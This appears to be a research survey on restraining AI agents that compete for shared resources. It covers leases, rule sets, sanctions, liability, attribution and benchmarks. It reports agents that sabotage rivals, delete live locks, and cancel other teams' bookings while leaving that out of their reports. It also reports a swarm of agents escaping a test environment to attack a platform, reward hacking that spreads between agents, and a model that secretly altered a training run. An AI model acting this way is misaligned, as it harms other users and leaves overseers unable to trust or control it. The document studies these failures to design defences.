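Programs often create a small *lock file* to show that they are using something, such as a database, and delete it when they finish. Other programs wait until the file is gone. If a program crashes, its lock file stays behind, and deleting it is routine maintenance. If the program is still running, deleting the lock file lets a second program write to the database at the same time, which can corrupt it. The command is the same in both cases, so a rule can distinguish them only if the state records who owns the lock and whether the owner is still running.

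*LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around such records. For each protected resource, the system stores a *lease*, which records the task and principal that hold the resource, when the lease expires, how to check that the task is healthy, and whether others can share the resource. If another agent's action would harm a healthy task, the system blocks it and suggests an alternative, such as using a different file. A principal can still authorise the harm with a token that covers one operation on one resource for a limited time.

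They tested it with two small language models on 60 new scenarios based on the conflict types in *ClashBench*. The table combines both models' results.

| Safeguard | Existing task disrupted | New task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 98% |
| Instruction to preserve existing tasks | 73% | 95% |
| List of banned operations | 0% | 11% |
| Leases | 0% | 92% |

The banned list prevented the harm but also blocked almost all the work, because it rejected operations by name even when nobody else was using the resource. Leases allowed the same operations wherever they were harmless. The models were small, with a few hundred million and about two billion parameters, and they chose from a fixed menu of actions, so the exact figures may not carry over to capable agents that can choose freely. The gap between 11% and 92% is still strong evidence that rules for shared resources need to account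 for ownership.

But the records must be right. An early version of LeaseGuard accepted a task's name as proof of ownership, so an agent could destroy a task's work by falsely giving that task's name. The later version also checks the principal, but it still treats a resource as free if a healthy task fails to renew its lease in time.

Somebody must also decide what counts as one resource. *Position* (2026) gives the example of a code file with two functions. A rule that reserves the whole file makes one agent wait for the other even if they are changing different functions, while a rule that reserves single functions requires far more record-keeping. Some overlaps are harmless, such as two agents adding lines to a shared log. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore proposes telling agents about a possible clash and letting them judge whether it matters. That suits agents that get in each other's way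 by accident, but an agent trying to make its rival fail could ignore the warning.

### Permitted actions that combine into harm

*Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (2026) describes two agents with full rights over the same virtual machine. One is trying to remove it permanently, and the other is trying to replace it by destroying it and creating a new one. If the second agent destroys the machine first, the first agent's command fails. The second agent then creates the replacement, and the first agent, which has kept retrying, destroys that too. Ownership does not help here, because both agents had the right to use every command they issued. But a refusal message stating what the other agent was trying to do would have let either of them stop and ask.

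*Parallel subagents*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, defines two tasks as independent if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. An operator could apply this programming test to agents, letting them work at the same time only on tasks that pass. But tasks that pass can still clash if they depend on a shared assumption that no single file contains, such as the format of a date.

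Testing combinations of permitted actions in advance quickly becomes impractical. A set of 100 actions has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, even ignoring the order of the actions and which agent takes each one.

Some dangerous combinations of permissions can be prevented by not giving them all to one agent. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, warn against giving one business assistant access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted contact with the outside world together, because a malicious page could get the assistant to send the data out. A milder rule would add the agent's history to the state, so that once an agent has read private data, it may no longer message outsiders.

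Even that rule can fail when there are several agents. One agent can read the private data and copy it into a shared file, and a second agent that has never accessed the original data can read the file and send it. To prevent this, the restriction has to apply to every file the data is copied into, and it can then spread to almost everything the agents produce.

### Rules for a shared backend

For the three agents in Anthropic's experiment, a set of rules could look like this:

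1. The server keeps a record of which principal owns each file, process and account. The original backend, the database and the system settings belong to the server's owner.
2. An agent may read the original backend and copy it into its own directory.
3. An agent may create, change and delete anything its own principal owns.
4. An agent may not change, stop or slow anything that belongs to someone else, except through a procedure the owner has set up.
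5. An agent may remove another's lock only after the server has confirmed that the process holding it has ended.
6. An agent may replace the live backend only after the server's owner has approved that version.
7. An agent must act under its own name and leave the logs on.
8. The server refuses everything else and reports the refusal to the principals.

These rules cover all the sabotage that Anthropic reported. Disabling accounts and shutting down rival processes break the fourth rule, and planting code disguised as another agent's breaks the seventh. Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions* quotes the company as saying that some of the malware copied itself. Under the fourth rule, such malware could spread only within its author's directory. So the second premise holds for the harm seen in this experiment, because people can describe the means in a page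 of rules, at least once they have seen them.

The rules still leave room for other harm. An agent can fill the disk with its own files or start so many processes that its rivals barely run. The fourth rule bans slowing a rival's process, but every busy process slows the others a little, so the server needs a numerical limit, such as 30% of the disk and processor time for each agent. An agent can also take a lock on the database and never release it. A time limit would fix that, but it could also interrupt an honest agent in the middle of a long update.

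The sixth rule has a different weakness. It prevents a fight over the live backend by leaving the decision to the server's owner, so no version goes live if the owner doesn't answer. An agent could make the owner less likely to answer by sending so many requests that its rivals' go unread.

The most serious gap is that the rules don't cover what agents say in messages. Suppose the Rust agent writes, under its own name, that the Go migration has been cancelled. The Go agent then deletes its own files, as the third rule allows, and loses a week's work, though neither agent has broken a rule. A ban on all messages would prevent this, but it would also prevent the explanations that led many of Anthropic's agents to make peace. A ban on false messages would be better, but the server can't check whether a message is true the way it checks who owns a file. It could require any cancellation to come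 directly from the principal concerned, which would stop this lie but not a false warning that a library is unsafe or a disk is about to fail.

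## Making the limits hold

A rule against disabling other users' accounts is of little use if an agent can break it and benefit. The fourth premise is that operators and authorities can enforce limits even on agents that would gain by breaking them. They can do this in four ways.

| Route | What it needs | Where AI agents make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Making the act impossible | An operator who controls the system the act passes through | Agents of rival owners may share no operator, and many copies can look for a flaw at once |
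| Sanctions by an authority | Detection, a known culprit, and something the culprit can lose | A punished agent can come back under a new name |
| Reciprocity between the parties | Repeated contact with a partner each side can recognise | An agent can exploit its partner thousands of times before a person notices |
| Liability of the principals | A link from the act to a principal who can pay | Often nobody knows whose agent it was |

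### Making the act impossible

Hard limits are the best way to control agents that multiply. File permissions apply to every copy of an agent, and the server checks them before allowing an action, so nobody has to identify a culprit or find a penalty that matters to it. On the shared backend, the server's owner could enforce most of the rules about files, processes and accounts this way.

The protection fails if an agent finds a way around it. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an investigation by the research organisation METR found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message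 board and that about 700 had carried out the attack.

An escape is more likely when there are many agents. Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. An agent that tries 20 times has a 0.2% chance of getting out. If 700 agents each try 20 times, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 75%. Copies of one model will often try the same things, which lowers the figure. But a single escape may be enough to let the others out if that agent tells them how it did it.

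### Punishing it afterwards

A sanction deters an agent that expects to lose more from the penalty than it gains from the breach. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, write this condition as *pS* ≥ Δ*π*, where *p* is the chance that evidence of the breach leads to a penalty, *S* is the size of the penalty, and Δ*π* is the extra profit from breaking the rule. If locking out a rival gains an agent 8 hours of machine time and the operator catches every lockout, a penalty of 8 hours cancels the gain. If the operator catches one in four, the penalty must be 32 hours. The gain and the chance of detection must also cover the same period, because an agent that breaks the rule ten times before anyone checks has profited from all ten breaches.

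An agent with only ten hours left can't lose 32. Even if it could, the loss would deter it only if the hours mattered to its task. Suspending the agent may achieve little, since its principal can start a copy under another name. If a penalty is too small for any of these reasons, an agent can accept it whenever the breach gains more than the penalty takes away, as a football player does when committing a strategic foul.

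Sanctions therefore work better when they fall on the principal's account. An operator could require each principal to deposit the value of 32 hours before admitting its agents, and keep the deposit after a breach. The principal could not recover the money by renaming the agent. But the deposit would also burden newcomers who intend no harm.

### The Institutional AI experiment

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested automatic sanctions in a simulated *Cournot market*, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, made the same two products and tried to maximize profits over many rounds. They could not talk to each other, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits, and kept notes for later rounds.

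The firms could collude by dividing the market. This experiment builds on a 2024 one by Lin and colleagues, in which each product's price was $100 minus half the quantity sold. One firm could make the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. If both firms compete in both products, each earns about $1,444 a round and buyers pay about $63 a unit. If each firm makes only the product that costs it less, it earns $1,800 a round and buyers pay $70 a unit.

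The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six configurations. Three paired a model with a copy of itself, and the other three paired two different models. They ran each configuration 15 times under each of three regimes, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

With no rules, the firms were told only to maximize profit. Under the written prohibition, they were also told in each prompt not to collude, divide markets or restrict output, and warned that somebody might be monitoring them. The third regime used a *governance graph*, a public, machine-readable list of the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them.

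| Standing | What happens to the firm | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Active | It trades freely | Evidence of collusion leads to a warning |
| Warning | It gets a public notice but pays nothing | The warning expires, or a fine follows |
| Fined | It loses 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and at least $200 | Good conduct restores its standing, and persistent collusion can lead to suspension |
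| Suspended | It may not produce for a fixed time, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |
| Credited | It has used credits for good conduct to reduce its penalty | It returns to active standing |

A program called the Oracle looked for evidence in the public market data. It checked whether the firms changed their output in step, whether their quantities stayed unusually similar, whether one firm dominated a product, and whether a firm specialised in one product. It used fixed thresholds and no language model. Another program, the Controller, then applied the penalty, but only if the graph allowed that move from the firm's current standing. It recorded every decision in a log and could not change earlier entries. Each round, each firm received a notice giving its own and its rival's standing, along with advice on how to recover. Neither program rewrote the firms' production decisions,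 though a suspension forced output to zero.

The researchers scored each run from 0 for no evidence of collusion to 4 for severe collusion. They compared how far each firm specialised, and how far one firm dominated each product, with the levels expected under ordinary competition.

| Result | No rules | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
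| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The graph reduced the average score in all six configurations. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok played itself, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini played itself. An instruction to preserve other agents' tasks also had little effect when Zhu and colleagues tried it on cases modelled on *ClashBench*.

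The deterrence condition helps explain why fines could work. In Lin's market, dividing the products earns each firm about $356 extra a round. A fine of 35% takes $630 of the $1,800 profit, so the expected fine cancels the gain if the chance of being fined is at least 56% each round. With a fine of 100%, the chance only needs to be about 20%.

The threat of a fine seldom stopped the firms from colluding, so the graph mostly corrected collusion after it had begun. In 81 of the 90 runs under the graph, the system imposed at least one sanction, usually starting in about the fifth round. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. This delay is acceptable in a market where five rounds of collusion add a few dollars to the price, but a sanction would come too late if an agent had already deleted a database.

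The study's biggest weakness is that the Oracle's evidence and the researchers' score rely on largely the same measures. A firm fined for specialising has a reason to specialise less, which improves the score whether or not buyers pay less. The firms' combined profits fell by 16%, but part of that probably came from the fines. The notices also told firms to diversify across products and avoid dividing the market, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the repeated advice.

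It was also easy to enforce a rule in this market because all the evidence was public and there were only two firms to monitor, each with a single, permanent identity. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds, and want to test larger markets and firms that can communicate. They did not test agents that copy themselves, change their names or tamper with the records.

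### Reciprocity without an authority

Two agents may keep to a limit without an authority to enforce it, as states at war sometimes do, if each expects the other to retaliate for a breach. Suppose they meet repeatedly in a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both get 3 if both keep the limit and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that agent gets 5. Let a payoff in the next round count *w* times as much as the same payoff now. If an agent cares equally about all rounds, *w* is the chance that there will be another one.

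An agent that keeps the limit forever gets

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + ... = 3/(1 − *w*).

If the other agent sees every violation and then retaliates permanently, a violator gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the limit is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, which holds when *w* is at least 0.5.

Now suppose the other agent sees each violation only with probability *q*. A violator that escapes notice can go back to keeping the limit and expect 3 a round again. Restraint is then at least as good as one violation if

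3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*[*q* + 3(1 − *q*)],

which simplifies to *w* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*). If the other agent sees one violation in four, *w* must be at least 0.8. Breaking the limit repeatedly until caught leads to the same condition. If *w* is the chance of another round, 0.5 corresponds to two rounds on average and 0.8 to five.

This calculation assumes that retaliation starts in the next round and never ends, that neither agent knows which round will be the last, and that nobody mistakes permitted behavior for a violation. It also assumes that a victim cannot tell from its own losses that the other agent broke the limit. Changing some of these assumptions changes the weight the agents need.

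| Situation | Weight on the future needed |
|---|---|
| The victim sees every violation | 0.50 |
| The victim sees every violation but retaliates for only two rounds | 0.62 |
| The victim sees one violation in four | 0.80 |
| The victim sees one in four, and half the violators it catches escape retaliation under a new name | 0.89 |

AI agents that deal with each other thousands of times a day have a lot of future business to lose, so *w* may be close to 1. But their speed also lets a violator collect 5 many times if detection is delayed. If retaliation starts only after *k* rounds, restraint is worthwhile when *w* to the power of *k* is at least 0.5. If *w* is 0.99, the delay can be at most 68 rounds. Agents that meet once a second complete 68 rounds in just over a minute, so software has to detect violations.

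Automatic detection makes mistakes, and permanent retaliation turns one mistake into an endless fight. If 1% of rounds produce a false alarm, restraint has only a 37% chance of lasting 100 rounds. Retaliating for just two rounds lets restraint resume after a false alarm, so it may be worth using even though it requires agents to put somewhat more weight on the future.

Even when reciprocity works, it protects only those who can retaliate. Two agents may leave each other's files alone while both ruin a third user's work. Reciprocity can also sustain harmful agreements, such as the price floor in Anthropic's pricing game.

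### Making principals pay

Liability is partly a way to get principals to adopt hard limits on their AI agents. A court can order a principal to pay for damage its agent causes, though it cannot deter the agent itself with threats. A company that expects to pay for a sabotaged database therefore has a reason to give its agents fewer access rights.

The obvious legal model is the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. But *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that this rule applies only when the employee has committed a tort, a civil wrong such as trespass or negligence. An AI agent that owes no legal duties cannot breach one, which is an argument for giving agents duties of their own. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) proposes using the law on human agents more cautiously, as a list of harms to avoid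 rather than rules to apply directly.

A victim can also argue that the principal was careless, but that is hard if the principal gave a harmless instruction and the agent chose a criminal way to carry it out. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, cite this difficulty as one reason to doubt that liability will be enough. Blaming only the principal may be unjust if the agent behaved far worse.

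Insurance is another reason for doubt. Suppose a company expects its agents to cause $10,000 of damage a year, and a $4,000 safeguard would halve that. The safeguard is worth buying if the company pays for the damage itself, but it saves the company nothing if insurance covers the damage for a fixed premium. An insurer could offer a discount for the safeguard, but it would need to know how well the safeguard works. Some workshop participants noted that insurance doesn't seem to have improved companies' cybersecurity much.

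Lawmakers disagree about who should be liable. The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three agents in the shared-backend experiment ran on one developer's model, so this would hold liable the party best able to change their behaviour. The draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for both users and makers of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

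*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules after the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. None of these proposals would help a victim who cannot find out whose agent caused the harm.

### Finding out whose agent it was

Agents of rival companies often have no common operator who can look up their owners. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which discusses a national identity layer for agents in China, argues that observation cannot replace attribution, because one can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still not know whom to hold legally responsible.

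Some possible identifiers do not single out an agent. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. But as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes, agents from the same release of a model have the same hash of its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The three Claude copies on the shared server would have had identical hashes. A useful identifier has to distinguish each running copy and link it to a principal. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes proposals for such identifiers and for activity logs that outsiders can audit, but says it is too early to tell whether they will work at scale.

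An agent built to do harm will probably not carry an honest identifier. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose tracing it through the company that hosts its model. Victims can see what the agent does but not which account pays for it, while the hosting company can see the account and the text going in and out of the model but not what the agent does elsewhere. Linking the agent to the account therefore requires a clue that both can see.

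Suppose an unknown agent is flooding a company's support desk. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts an unusual reference code in a reply and notes when the agent reads it. It then asks hosting companies to search their logs from a short period around that time for the code. A match identifies the account. An operator can hide by stripping out such codes before the text reaches the model. The researchers therefore also use clues that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of subject and layout on a web page, so that removing them makes the agent do its job badly.

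In tests of the method, simple codes identified the right session almost every time when the operator did not try to evade them, and the subtler clues still worked despite deliberate attempts to disguise them. The method depends on an honest hosting company that keeps its logs, and it cannot trace agents whose owners run the models on their own machines. It also requires a way to show the agent text. An agent that suspects a trap might pass the text to a rival, whose account would then match too.

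The intrusion at Hugging Face shows why a quick way to contact the right company would help. Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in its own tests. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene, so the connection became clear only when the two investigations came together.

Logs are more useful if their owner cannot quietly rewrite them. A company can send an outside body a hash of each day's log. If the company later produces an altered log, its hash will not match the one already sent. A matching hash does not prove that the original log was complete, because an agent may have taken actions it did not record.

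### Using access as leverage

Rival companies' agents may have no common operator, but they often need the same marketplaces, cloud services and code repositories. Those platforms can make access depend on good conduct. Losing an account on a large marketplace may hurt a seller more than a fine imposed years later, and the marketplace can close the account without a court order.

The AI AGENT Act, introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would create a registration system for AI agents on consumer platforms. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, companies that provide agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission and certify that they follow duties on security, privacy and loyalty to the user. Their agents would have to keep auditable records in real time. Platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair terms, but could impose security conditions and revoke a malicious agent's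 access. The commission could remove a company from the register, which would shut out all its agents at once, including any new copies started under other names.

The bill would not settle who pays for an agent's mistakes. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs far more than the user expected, existing rules do not make clear who must pay. The bill also does not address agents that operate a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. Mandatory access might also give attackers another way into a platform.

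Authorities can also use access to gain some hold over foreign developers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the AI LEAD Act would bar foreign developers from deploying their systems in the United States unless they name someone there who can receive legal papers. This matters only to developers that want American customers. Controlling access does not restrain an agent that breaks in or a government that is not interested in the market.

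### Agents that must follow the law

Some legal scholars would build the restraint into the agent itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey the law even when their principals would prefer otherwise. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders, as well as illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. If its principal told it to win a contract, it could offer a lower price but not break into a rival's server. The limit would apply wherever the agent operated, including on machines whose owners had set no rules.

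The law already expects people who act for others to keep within limits. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the law of agency developed on the assumption that human agents remain responsible for their own violations. An employee told to sabotage a competitor may refuse for fear of prison. An AI agent has no such fear, so a principal could use it to do things few employees would agree to.

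The case is strongest for governments, since officials often have immunity and a state can pay their damages from public funds. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that governments should verify that agents will obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before giving them official powers.

An agent that follows the law has to work out what the law requires, which is easy for a ban on deleting a stranger's files but much harder for rules that depend on what is reasonable. Strict obedience could also make the law harsher than lawmakers intended, because people rarely expect the authorities to enforce every minor rule every time. The law also has gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that acts which are harmless when people do them may be harmful at the speed and scale of AI, and that many offences depend on intent, which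 is hard to apply to a machine.

The proposal also depends on training that works. The written prohibition in the Cournot markets barely changed how the firms behaved, though training may succeed where an instruction in a prompt did not. A rival owner would want proof that the other side's agent had this training, but as with arms inspections, providing it might reveal too much.

The problem is worse between hostile states, because one state's law may permit attacks on another. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies conflict and arms control, describes how two states' cyber agents could escalate. The attacking agent might learn that more aggressive attacks get through, while the defending agent learns that striking back works better than blocking. No higher authority can penalize either state, and a victim that cannot identify its attacker quickly may retaliate against the wrong country.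 SIPRI proposes common norms for how agents treat one another, and neutral test environments where agents from different developers can interact. It says no framework yet requires or enables AI companies to run such tests together.

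## Testing whether agents stay within the limits

Testers have to put agents into conflicts and record whether they respect limits that no technical control enforces, and what they do when a hard limit blocks their first choice. A file permission is easier to check, because an operator can try to violate it.

### Taking what another task is using

In each of the 268 cases in *ClashBench*, a new task needs something that a running task already holds, such as a network port, a file lock or disk space. In 20 of the cases, it is an everyday resource such as a meeting room. The researchers give the new task to an agent with enough access rights to stop the old one, but don't tell the agent who owns the old task or whether it may be disturbed. A careful agent would look for a way to complete both tasks and, if there was none, explain the clash and let the user decide.

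Such a test is useless if the new task fails for an unrelated reason, so the researchers kept a case only if it passed four checks. The new task had to succeed when the resource was free. The old task had to run properly and be shown to hold the resource. The new task then had to run into the intended obstacle, and it had to succeed once the old task released the resource. The researchers also hid the grading scripts from the agent.

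The researchers used two measures. The *successful preemption rate* is the share of runs in which the new task succeeded and the old one failed a health check. Fixed programs check both conditions. The *deliberate interference rate* is the share of runs in which the agent intentionally acted against what the old task held, whether or not this worked. An AI judge decides this from the full record of the run, and it was right in 98% of the 50 cases the researchers checked by hand.

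The researchers tested 30 combinations of 17 models and three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Agents completed their new task and displaced the old one in 44.5% of runs, and interfered deliberately in 57.1%. The safest combination, Claude Sonnet 5 in the Claude Code harness, displaced the old task in 25.2% of runs, while Qwen3.8-Max in the same harness did so in 61.2%.

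| What the old task holds | Deliberate interference | Old task displaced |
|---|---|---|
| A name or address that only one task can use, such as a port | 84.0% | 48.6% |
| A shared setting that anyone can overwrite | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| A lock or reservation | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| Part of a fixed quota, such as disk space | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| Capacity that tasks can share at reduced speed | 27.3% | 13.9% |

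Agents interfered least when both tasks could run at once, though more slowly. An explicit lock gave surprisingly little protection. The old task failed in slightly more of the lock cases than the judge identified as deliberate interference, so testing only for bad intentions would have missed some of the damage.

Most of the interference came from agents that had noticed the clash. Agents explicitly noticed it in 64.7% of runs, and they interfered in 68.5% of those. One agent found that another process held a lock, wrote "Let me clear the lock file and try again", and deleted the lock while its owner was still working. Even when agents told the user about the clash, they usually didn't wait for an answer. They interfered before the user could decide in 65.6% of these runs, and stopped to let the user decide in 19.4%.

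The researchers then added a sentence asking agents to avoid affecting existing work. This slightly reduced both displacement, to 38.2%, and deliberate interference, to 49.9%. The written prohibition in the simulated Cournot markets had a similarly small effect. A sentence allowing agents to stop local processes raised both rates by six to eight percentage points. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while referring to it in their reasoning.

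In 31.9% of the successful takeovers the researchers audited, the agent claimed success in its final report without mentioning the clash or what it had done about it. For example, an agent running on Qwen3.8-Max had to book an eight-seat room for a client meeting. It cancelled another team's recurring meeting to free the room, then reported only that it had booked the room and sent the invitations.

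The researchers describe *ClashBench* as a stress test, not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. Every case contains a conflict by design, everything runs on a single machine, and most combinations faced each case only once. The old task was an ordinary program that could not fight back, so the results show how readily an agent makes the first hostile move, but not how a fight between two agents would develop.

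### How rule-breaking spreads

Agents that work in groups can pick up rule-breaking from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total. The design and predictions for each experiment were fixed beforehand. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. Their instructions were to report any task they could not complete and not to write code aimed at particular tests. Agents that cheated wrote code that returned the wrong answer for the faulty test.

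When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could read each other's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before there were any submissions to read. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work.

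Rejecting the cheat did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, cheating fell from 96% to 68% when the record said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized its author. In another, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to do it, so an operator who records a breach where they can read the details may spread the method along with the warning.

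Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. When the record showed one instance of cheating but not whether the system had accepted it, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning that identified the faulty test and the rule, and to two after two warnings. When the record marked the cheating as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

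Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna alone, and in most of them the researcher supplied the first cheat.

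Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found a much weaker effect. They put 1,260 agents from seven models into teams of three, with a scripted fourth member. When this member said it had cheated, 66.2% of the agents cheated, compared with 62.9% when it said nothing and 55.7% when it said it had reported the problem honestly. The difference was probably small partly because each agent had a different task, so a teammate's confession gave it no code to copy. Most of the agents also cheated without encouragement, which left less room for an increase. Telling half the teams that a human auditor reviewed their chat doubled how often agents discussed their tasks, which they had been ordered not to do.

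In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which the researchers did not plant the first cheat. They asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could post on a board, message each other and study every accepted proof in a shared library. Their instructions forbade any attempt to bypass the checks.

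In the first hour, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one found that the grader let it redefine the symbols in a theorem, which could turn an unproved conjecture into a trivially true statement. The grader accepted such files and put them in the library for everyone to study. Within 27 minutes, the agents had run out of problems. About 14% of the agents used the exploit, while a quarter audited submissions, refused to take part or filed complaints. As Vaid notes, the agents that reported the cheat had no tools to stop it spreading.

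Sabotaging a rival differs from fooling a grader, but a limit on sabotage could erode in the same way if one agent broke it and visibly got what it wanted. Testers should therefore examine groups as well as single agents, and include runs in which one member has already broken a rule.

### Differences between models

The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and gives cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates at the high end of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, which closely resembles the conflicts in *ClashBench*, an agent that had to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was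 still using, and finished without reporting it.

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so the choice of model matters a lot. The smaller differences are less certain. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. The earlier Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, so rates can also change quickly between versions.

The range was much narrower in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Its researchers gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models hacking exercises with set boundaries, and each model crossed them in 7.8% to 14.1% of 475 runs, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). When asked afterwards, the models described this as wrong less than half the time. The institute found no link between cheating and capability and suspects that differences in training explain the results,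 CyberScoop reports.

For its own agents, a company can choose a model that rarely breaks the limits. The owner of a marketplace or a shared server usually can't choose its visitors' models, so the owner has to test the limits against the worst agents likely to turn up.

### What to measure

To measure the effect of a set of limits, a tester needs two groups of runs. In the restricted group, agents compete under the limits. The control group uses the same models, tasks and access rights, but runs without the limits in a sealed copy of the environment. The tester should assign runs to the groups at random, and record both breaches of the limits and harm done by permitted means. The table shows invented results from 1,000 runs in each group.

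| Result | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Acts of a kind the limits ban | 300 | 10 |
| Rivals' hours lost to those acts | 900 | 40 |
| Rivals' hours lost to other acts | 100 | 460 |
| Harmful runs that the agent's report left out | 30% | 45% |
| Hours of useful work completed | 5,000 | 4,600 |

The limits halved total harm, from 1,000 hours to 500. A tester who counted only breaches would have put the reduction at 97%. The limits prevented 860 hours of harm by banned means, but agents did 360 more hours of harm by permitted means, which offset 42% of that reduction. Useful work also fell by 400 hours, so the net gain was only 100 hours if an hour of lost work counts the same whoever loses it. Agents also concealed a larger share of the remaining harm, which would make it harder for the operator to repair.

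The tester should compare total harm over the same period, not harm per fight, because limits can make fights more frequent. The tester should also watch for failing agents, which may break few rules only because they do very little. DigiconAsia describes a simulation of small societies in which agents running GPT-5 Mini committed only two crimes, but all of them "died" within a week because they neglected essential needs.

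Breaches are easier to count if the tester plants opportunities for them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) describes tasks with built-in loopholes and says software can detect when an agent uses them. A tester could similarly leave a rival's password in a readable file and record every use of it. AI judges can help detect less predictable breaches. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports that an AI judge was very good at recognising cheating in clear cases, but whether an action counts as interference will often be less clear.

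Testers should measure harm from the state of the system, because agents' own accounts are unreliable. *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study of agents in a live environment, describes several cases in which agents reported that they had completed a task when the system showed otherwise. Testers can use the gap between an agent's report and the system's records as a measure of concealment. Questioning the agent also helps. In one experiment, Anthropic found that a Gemini model had secretly altered a training run and let it appear successful, then disclosed the change only when asked directly.

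If operators fine agents based on certain measures, testers need different measures to judge the result. The Institutional AI experiment used largely the same measures for both.

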